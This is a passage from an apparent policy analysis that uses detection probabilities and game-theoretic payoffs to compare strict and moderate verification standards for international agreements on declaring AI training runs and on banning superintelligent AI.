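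The choice therefore depends on how much harder a strict agreement would be to conclude. If the log-normal belief is right, a strict standard, with a p of 0.92, leaves a 5 per cent chance of an undeterred rival, and a moderate one, with a p of 0.81, leaves 16 per cent. In Gan's payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race is worth 1, and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. With these numbers, and leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the strict standard is better only if it is at least 88 per cent as likely to be accepted as the moderate one.

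The result changes if an unanswered breach is much worse than an open race. With an unanswered breach valued at −20 instead of 0.6, the strict standard is better even if it is only about half as likely to be accepted.

This favours the moderate standard for a duty to declare training runs. Both countries may already train models of any size, so one undeclared run is unlikely to be far worse than the open race without an agreement. If the median gain ratio is near 1, it seems reasonable to aim for a probability p of about 0.8 that a run is detected before it pays off, together with penalties fixed in advance and a quick response. The case for 0.92 or more is much stronger for a ban on superintelligent AI, because a single missed breach could defeat the ban's whole purpose.

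The detection probability that matters is the one on the least-watched route to cheating, as Baker and colleagues also note. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could reach even 0.8 for hidden chips.
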